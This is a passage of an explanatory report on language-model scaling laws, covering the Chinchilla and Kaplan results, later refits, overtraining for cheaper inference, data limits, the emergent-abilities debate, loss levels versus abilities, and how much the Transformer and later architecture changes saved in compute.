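In another method, the team trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run within a budget used the same compute. For each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models were too small to learn enough and the largest were trained on too little text. At the lowest points of these curves, model size grew as C^0.49 and the number of training tokens as C^0.51, where C is compute.

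A third estimate, from fitting a single formula to all the final losses, gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for text. All three estimates meant that developers should increase parameters and text at about the same rate. The 2020 advice was to increase parameters much faster than text.

DeepMind tested this against Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. The three methods put the best size for Gopher's training compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion, on about four times as much text as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent, and it did worse than Gopher on only four tasks.

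The comparison did not isolate the effect of the split, because the team also changed the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments), modified the tokenizer and stored the weights at higher precision. In a trial at 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the higher precision clearly lowered the loss on their own. In a cleaner test, the team trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size DeepMind's method recommended, beat the one with 4.7 billion, the size the 2020 law recommended.

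### The formula

DeepMind's formula for the loss L has three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which no amount of training can remove. A/N^a is the loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in language. B/D^b is the loss from training on a limited amount of text. The last two terms add up to the *reducible loss*. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Putting the sizes of three models into the formula shows what limited each one's performance.

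| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher has 60 percent more parameters than GPT-3, but this lowered its predicted loss by only 0.01, because nearly all its reducible loss came from having too little training text. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, which raised its predicted loss slightly, but its larger training set lowered the loss by much more.

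The best split follows from the formula and from the rule that training compute is about 6ND. With C fixed, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D, which must equal C/(6N). Suppose the developer adds 1 percent to the parameters and takes 1 percent off the tokens. The size term falls by about 0.34 percent of itself, since a is 0.34, and the data term rises by about 0.28 percent of itself. The trade is worth making until the gain and the loss are equal:

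a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best model size, and the best number of tokens follows:

N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (bB/aA)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

With the published constants, the optimal number of parameters N grows as C^0.45 and the optimal amount of training text D as C^0.55, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a model should have 2.8 times the parameters and be trained on 3.5 times the text.

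The same two lines show how fast the loss falls. The size term is proportional to N^−a. Since N grows as C^(b/(a+b)), the size term falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). The data term is proportional to D^−b, and D grows as C^(a/(a+b)), so it falls at exactly the same rate. For a developer who always chooses the best split, therefore:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

### What ten times the compute buys

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent ab/(a+b) is 0.154. Ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.154, or 70 percent, of the reducible loss, a hundred times leaves 49 percent, and a thousand times leaves 35 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). If training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models since 2020, that increase would take nearly three years.

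This is much smaller than the millionfold increase in the 2020 law, but the two figures measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law without a floor, so their figure is the compute needed to halve the whole loss. DeepMind's formula has a floor, E, and only the part of the loss above it can fall. For Chinchilla that part is about 0.25 out of 1.94, and ten times the compute would take about 0.07 off the loss, or 4 percent. A reduction of this size can matter, since the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is slightly smaller, at 0.06, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model.

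Outsiders soon used the formula to make forecasts. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from early 2023, assumed that GPT-4 would have 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and calculated a loss of 1.87. The calculation is easy, but the result depended entirely on those two guesses.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error to its learning rate schedule. The *learning rate* sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and a training program usually lowers it as the run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for all their models. When they evaluated a model a tenth of the way through, its learning rate had not yet come down, so its loss was higher than it would have been under a schedule of that shorter length.

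Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounted for very little. They rebuilt the 2020 set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one feature at a time, using two collections of web text and more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent x in N ∝ C^x, which describes how fast the best model size N grows with compute C. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.88 before adjusting for batch size and 0.73 afterwards.

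| Set-up | x on OpenWebText2 | x on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 recipe | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for around 10 percent of the computation in a large model but about 90 percent in the smallest models. The 2020 study left this layer out of its compute counts, so small models appeared to need far less compute than they did. They therefore seemed the best choice at small compute budgets, and the best model size appeared to rise steeply as budgets grew.

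*Warmup* is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. These models needed extra tokens to finish warmup, and once the compute budget covered those tokens, nearly all additional compute seemed best used to make the model larger. The fixed batch size had a similar effect, because the small models made only a few hundred parameter updates.

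Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer by a different method. They simulated the DeepMind study using only small models and the 2020 study's way of counting parameters, and obtained coefficients close to the 2020 ones. Under both explanations, the advice to build very large models came from the counting methods and settings used in small experiments. The 2020 study correctly found that loss falls predictably with scale, but it was wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data.

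### Refitting Chinchilla

DeepMind's formula also had an error. With the published constants, the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, yet DeepMind trained Chinchilla at 20, which is about what its other two methods recommended. To investigate the discrepancy, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart.

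| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | about 90× | about 49× |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the errors so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. This also explains why the published range for the growth exponent for model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The team had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

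Under the refit, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss, but there is less to remove because the irreducible loss is higher. For Chinchilla the second effect is larger, so ten times the compute would lower its loss by about 0.05, compared with 0.07 under the published constants.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up under further checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's table did not match the network layouts listed beside them for any of the 50 models, with differences of up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the formula with three different sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept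 it constant across compute budgets, while adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio drift as budgets grew. The second kind of error resembles the one in the 2020 study, which left out the embedding table.

Chinchilla is an example of a better training method reducing the compute needed to reach a given loss. The refitted formula implies that a model that divided its compute between parameters and training data as Chinchilla did could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Anyone who read the paper could then make the same saving without paying for DeepMind's experiments.

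### Why developers train past the optimum

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of *training* compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers of later models have deliberately trained on far more tokens per parameter, because running a model after training also takes compute. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model half the size needs half as much compute to run.

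The refitted formula predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters can match Chinchilla's loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla did. Training it takes 30 percent more compute, but it then uses 70 billion fewer operations for every token it processes. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added running costs to the scaling formula and also concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer.

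Making up for fewer parameters with more data becomes less efficient as models shrink. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would need 21 times Chinchilla's training tokens and five times its training compute to match it. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the part of the loss that depends on model size would alone exceed Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. Small models have since overtaken Chinchilla, but their developers had better data and methods, which change the constants in the scaling law.

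Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to see how far the approach could go, and quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overstates how much extra tokens help at such extremes. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem. In its tests, the DeepMind formula mispredicted losses by 11.8 to 13.4 percent, while a formula designed to account for running costs, and fitted partly to overtrained models, was off by less than 0.72 percent.

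A model can be moderately larger or smaller than the best size without needing much more training compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Developers can therefore choose a size in this range that is convenient to run.

### When the text runs out

In DeepMind's formula, every training token is new text. DeepMind estimated from training curves that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion. *GPT-4 Predictions* cited two estimates of how much good text existed in the world, about 10 trillion tokens and 3.2 trillion. If either was roughly right, the largest compute-optimal models would have to repeat text, use lower-quality text or train on model-written text.

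Developers were already repeating some of their training text. Like GPT-3, Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. It went through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times but saw only part of most other sources. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tested the effect of repetition in a large set of controlled experiments. Training on the same text several times lowered the loss, contrary to earlier advice, but each pass helped less than the one before. The study replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data, in which the first pass counts in full and the combined value of all further passes approaches a ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes how a single fitted constant controls how quickly repeats lose value.

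A newer variant, from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), also covers rewritten text. It counts each repeated or paraphrased token as a fraction of a fresh one. It adds three constants, which describe the method of reusing the text, to the five in DeepMind's formula. The resulting formula gives the lowest loss that a developer can reach with a fixed collection of text, however much compute is available. Only more text, or a better way of reusing it, can lower the loss beyond that limit.

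The formula has no term for data quality, which also affects performance. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on another collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study from the Chinese company DeepSeek which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is of higher quality. A developer that cleans its data therefore has to refit the formula's constants before relying on it.

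### Newer formulas and the unknown floor

DeepMind's formula adds the size term to the data term, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of runs. One was a published set called Farseer, with 404 combinations of size and data, and the other was their own set of 134. In both, increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They changed the formula by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

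L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. The best-fitting k was about 0.31 for Meta's own runs and between 0.41 and 0.45 for Farseer. The change mattered most when a small model was trained on a great deal of text or a large one on little. It also improved extrapolation. On three runs larger than any in the fit to Meta's own data, DeepMind's formula was off by 5.2 percent on average and the new one by 0.7 percent. A 5 percent error is larger than the improvement Chinchilla would have got from ten times the compute. On the largest Farseer runs, however, the errors were 2.5 percent for DeepMind's formula and 2.3 percent for the new one, and on DeepMind's original measurements the two did about equally well.

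The new fit also gives a lower estimate of E, the floor on loss. E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 for the Farseer runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 for Meta's own runs. The floors of the two sets are not comparable because the sets use different text, but within each set both formulas describe the same measurements. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that perfect prediction is possible. No run in either set comes close to levelling off, so the data are not enough to separate permanent loss from loss that is only falling slowly.

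The choice of formula matters for any forecast far beyond the data. On Meta's runs, ten times the compute removes 31 percent of the loss above a floor of 1.75 under DeepMind's formula, and 21 percent of the loss above a floor of 1.14 under the new one. A hundredfold increase in compute would lower a loss of 2.4 to 2.06 under DeepMind's formula and to 1.92 under the new one.

The best split of compute between parameters and tokens is equally sensitive. Under the new formula, the best number of tokens per parameter falls for the Farseer data as budgets grow, but rises for Meta's own runs. At budgets ten times larger than those in the Farseer data, the ratios from the two formulas differ by a factor of about ten. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is best understood as a measurement for one kind of data, one training recipe and one range of budgets.

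Other recent studies question the methods behind the 2022 results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the fixed-budget experiments, in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point. Real valleys are steeper on one side, and researchers do not always sample them evenly around the bottom. Both problems shift the estimate, which can lead to a poor split between model size and data on a large run. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies three faults in the formula. It sets no upper limit on loss, so it can predict that a tiny model will do worse than random guessing. It cannot represent *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. It also cannot separate compute from the amount of text, and the two must be separated when text is repeated.

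*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) goes further and recommends abandoning the two-variable formula, which it describes as a poor fit with no theoretical basis. It proposes training a small neural network to predict loss from model size and data instead. Hoffmann and colleagues had partly justified the formula with mathematical results for simpler cases, which suggested exponents of about one half, but their measured exponents were well below that. The 2026 study still found that a power law fitted about ten times better than an exponential curve when only model size varied.

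Developers who only want to predict their next large run can avoid much of this dispute by training a series of small models at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and fitting a simple curve of loss against compute. In the Meta study, this was the most accurate method near the best split, with an average error of 0.8 percent, against 3.5 percent for DeepMind's formula. The curve applies to only one training recipe, so a sudden break in it, like the one in OpenAI's loss in 2026, suggests that the developer changed something besides the amount of compute.

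## Does better text prediction bring new abilities?

Scaling laws predict loss, but people who use a model care whether it can answer a question, write working code or add two numbers. A model could learn to add without its loss changing noticeably, because sums are rare in ordinary text. Still, models with lower loss usually do better at most tasks, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly to test whether that pattern would continue at a larger scale.

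### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them all with *few-shot prompting*. Each prompt contained solved examples of a task, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. No parameters changed during the test, so the model had to rely on what it had learned from predicting text.

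| Task (percent correct) | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Likeliest continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 33.5 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Three-digit addition | under 10 | under 10 | under 10 | 80.2 |

On most tasks, accuracy rose fairly steadily with model size. Larger models also made better use of examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, adding examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7 to 22.0 percent but raised the largest model's from 76.2 to 86.4 percent.

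Arithmetic improved abruptly rather than steadily. The model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit sums about half the time and almost nothing harder. The model with 175 billion solved every two-digit addition and four fifths of the three-digit ones. To check whether the larger model had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of its mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, were also the kind people make when calculating.

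### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI built training methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale. It then trained models by the same recipe with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L = aC^b + c

C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the large run began, without using partial results, and GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code was very close to the forecast.

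OpenAI also forecast one ability, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the method only worked on problems that every smaller model used in the forecast could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it could only forecast skills that those models already had to some degree.

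Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Smaller models did worse on it as their size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Emergent abilities

Nine months before GPT-4's release, Jason Wei and colleagues named such surprises in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Plotted against training compute, the score stays near chance over a wide range and then rises well above chance.

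| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions from BIG-bench | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The same arithmetic questions | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10^23 FLOP |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

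The training compute needed for an ability depends on the model as well as the task. LaMDA needed about five times as much as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic. Wei and colleagues made the same point, listing 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute did better than chance. PaLM's training text contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its tokenizer split numbers into digits, but nobody had run the experiments needed to tell which of these differences mattered.

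On the word-meaning task, however, greater scale was enough. When GPT-3 failed it, Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM reads in one direction, as GPT-3 does, but it succeeded when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

Some methods work only in large models. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering maths problems worked better than asking for the answer directly only when the model had been trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at around 100 billion. Later work lowered the threshold for instruction fine-tuning to 11 billion parameters by using a different architecture.

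### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of n tokens completely right with probability p^n. For an answer of ten tokens:

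| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Correct tokens out of ten, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose each answer on a test is ten tokens long. A model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.80 to 0.95 gets only one or two more tokens right per answer, but the share of answers it gets exactly right rises from about 11% to 60%. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand exactly right, so it will probably score zero on a hundred-question test and appear to have no skill. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the three Stanford researchers acknowledged is not true of real models, but its curves look much like the published ones.

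"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. The paper used GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scoring each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it showed steady improvement instead of a jump. With exact scoring and many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Among BIG-bench results that other researchers had labelled emergent, over 92 percent involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match or a right-or-wrong mark on a multiple-choice question. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice marks jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

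Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 ways of scoring and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations, so some will show a jump by chance. They said that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Replies to the metric argument

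Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They measured loss on six of their BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved even for small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they noted that several of their examples were classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice, so the lack of partial credit for intermediate steps cannot explain a jump.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports other responses to the Stanford paper. Wei said that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said the paper does not explain which scores will jump or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. Li's objection is harder to answer. The table above shows that a smooth rise in per-token probability can produce a jump in score, but to forecast when the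 jump will happen, a developer would need to know how fast that probability will rise and how many tokens in a row the model must get right. For a long piece of software, nobody knows either figure in advance.

Later experiments found jumps in ability that remain under different scoring methods. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions throughout training, scoring them by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct choice, and by the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained models to do addition, using different random starting points. It scored each model by its loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, which is a continuous measure. The results still fell into two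 clusters, so training runs that differ only by chance can end with or without the skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point.

The last two studies used small models, and their results may not carry over to large ones. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others, and that researchers still cannot tell which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

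A rival explanation does not depend on scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA fit this explanation, since the larger models were the ones that benefited from examples. It would mean that many separate jumps come from one general skill. But that skill also improves with scale, and the explanation does not predict how large a model must be for the skill to be good enough for a given task.

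### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a difficulty that continuous scoring does not remove. The paper, which has the same lead author as the 2023 one, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct token, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the particular wrong answers offered.

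Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three wrong ones. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly. If one wrong answer gets 0.5, the model chooses that instead. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' scores and training compute for each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40 percent when they rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed choices counted, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, hardly helped here. The models had no more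 than 13 billion parameters, so the percentages may differ for today's largest systems, but the mechanism applies to any multiple-choice test. Averages over many tests are easier to forecast because fluctuations on single questions partly cancel.

### Loss levels and abilities

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the boldest claim for a link between prediction and ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He matched successive loss levels on OpenAI's code with what its models could do:

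| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | A later model | New results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

These small differences compound over a long text, as the errors did in the ten-token example. If the figures are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gives a typical 100-token stretch of the code about 3,000 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, and the model at 0.76 gives it about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. This may be why modest reductions in loss matter so much for long proofs and programs, although predicting someone else's code is not the same as writing code that works.

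If abilities follow loss, it should not matter whether a developer lowers the loss with more compute or with a better method. The exam-question study from 2024 supports this, and so do Wei and colleagues' plots for Gopher and Chinchilla, in which MMLU scores rise as perplexity falls, much as they rise with compute. But in those two families perplexity fell as compute rose, so the plots cannot show which one mattered.

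Pachocki matched the levels to the abilities afterwards, and wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He does not know what the next level will bring. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz added that almost everything about the models was improving over the same years, so a correlation between loss and mathematical skill does not show that the loss caused the skill. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had nearly the same loss despite a large difference in ability. The next test of whether lower loss brings new abilities may come soon, because loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in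 pretraining loss*.

OpenAI listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. It misses the gains from post-training and does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. OpenAI reports loss on its own code because its researchers rely on that figure, but it says code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. OpenAI also expects that as loss approaches its floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability, so a drop of 0.05 may bring a larger gain at 0.7 than at 0.9.

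Comparisons between companies are harder still, because developers use different test sets and divide text into tokens differently. A tokenizer that cuts a passage into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, which had a loss of 0.819, directly with OpenAI's models only because it had OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead, which divides the loss by the length of the text rather than by the number of tokens.

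## How much did the Transformer and later architectures contribute?

Nearly every large language model since 2018 has used the Transformer, a network design published in June 2017 by eight researchers working at Google. It displaced recurrent networks, and in controlled experiments it accounts for more of the gain in training efficiency than any other change in method. Its advantage grows with the amount of compute, so no single number describes the gain. Most later changes to the design have helped much less.

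### From recurrence to attention

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and, at each one, updates a fixed-length list of numbers called the *hidden state*, which serves as its memory. The most successful recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds learned gates that control how much of this memory to keep, overwrite and pass on.

Reading in sequence causes two problems. The network cannot process the thousandth token before the 999th, so a chip that could do thousands of multiplications at once is idle much of the time. Also, any information the network needs from the tenth token has to be preserved through hundreds of updates to a fixed-length list.

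Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and let tokens draw on one another directly through *attention*. Earlier systems had added attention to a recurrent network. The new design kept attention and a simple network that processes each token separately. One attention step works as follows:

1. The network multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, each a short list of numbers.
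2. It compares a token's query with another token's key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A high score means that the other token is relevant.
3. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, then turns them into positive weights that add up to one. This last operation is the *softmax*.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and the sum goes into the token's new representation.

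In one formula, with Q, K and V for all the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a model has read "The keys that the guard dropped were", and the scores of *keys*, *guard* and *dropped* for *were* are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new representation of *were* comes mostly from *keys*. The division in step 3 keeps long lists from producing very large scores, which would give one token nearly all the weight and make the network learn very slowly.

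The 2017 model ran eight attention operations in parallel in each attention layer so that each could learn a different relationship. Attention ignores word order, so the model also added numbers to each token to mark its position. When a Transformer is trained to predict text, it gives later tokens a weight of zero because they include the answer.

A Transformer connects any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are in the text. During training the whole passage is already known, so the chip can work on all positions at once. The work is mostly multiplying large matrices, which graphics chips do very fast. Once trained, the model still has to write one token at a time.

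The disadvantage is that attention needs a lot of computation for long passages. For a passage of n tokens and a representation of d numbers, the arithmetic in an attention layer grows as n² × d, and in a recurrent layer as n × d². With n = 70 and d = 512, these come to about 2.5 million and 18 million, so attention needs less arithmetic. It needs more when n is larger than d.

The first Transformers translated text. Researchers scored them with BLEU, which rates translations on a scale up to 100 by how closely they match human ones.

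| English to German | BLEU | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP |

The base Transformer beat Google's recurrent system with a seventh of the compute. The base model trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips, and the large model took three and a half days.

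### LSTMs and Transformers at small scale

In their 2020 scaling-law study, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, in passages of the same length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters. They did worse on later tokens, as one would expect, since an LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-length state. The study compared models by number of parameters, so it did not show how much compute a Transformer saves.

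In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) directly measured how much the Transformer and later architectures contributed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had estimated from hundreds of published models that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The MIT group wanted to know which methods were responsible for that reduction.

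They began with *ablations*, experiments that replace one component of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. They made each change to a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
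| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | The 2017 position pattern | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU in the per-token network | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

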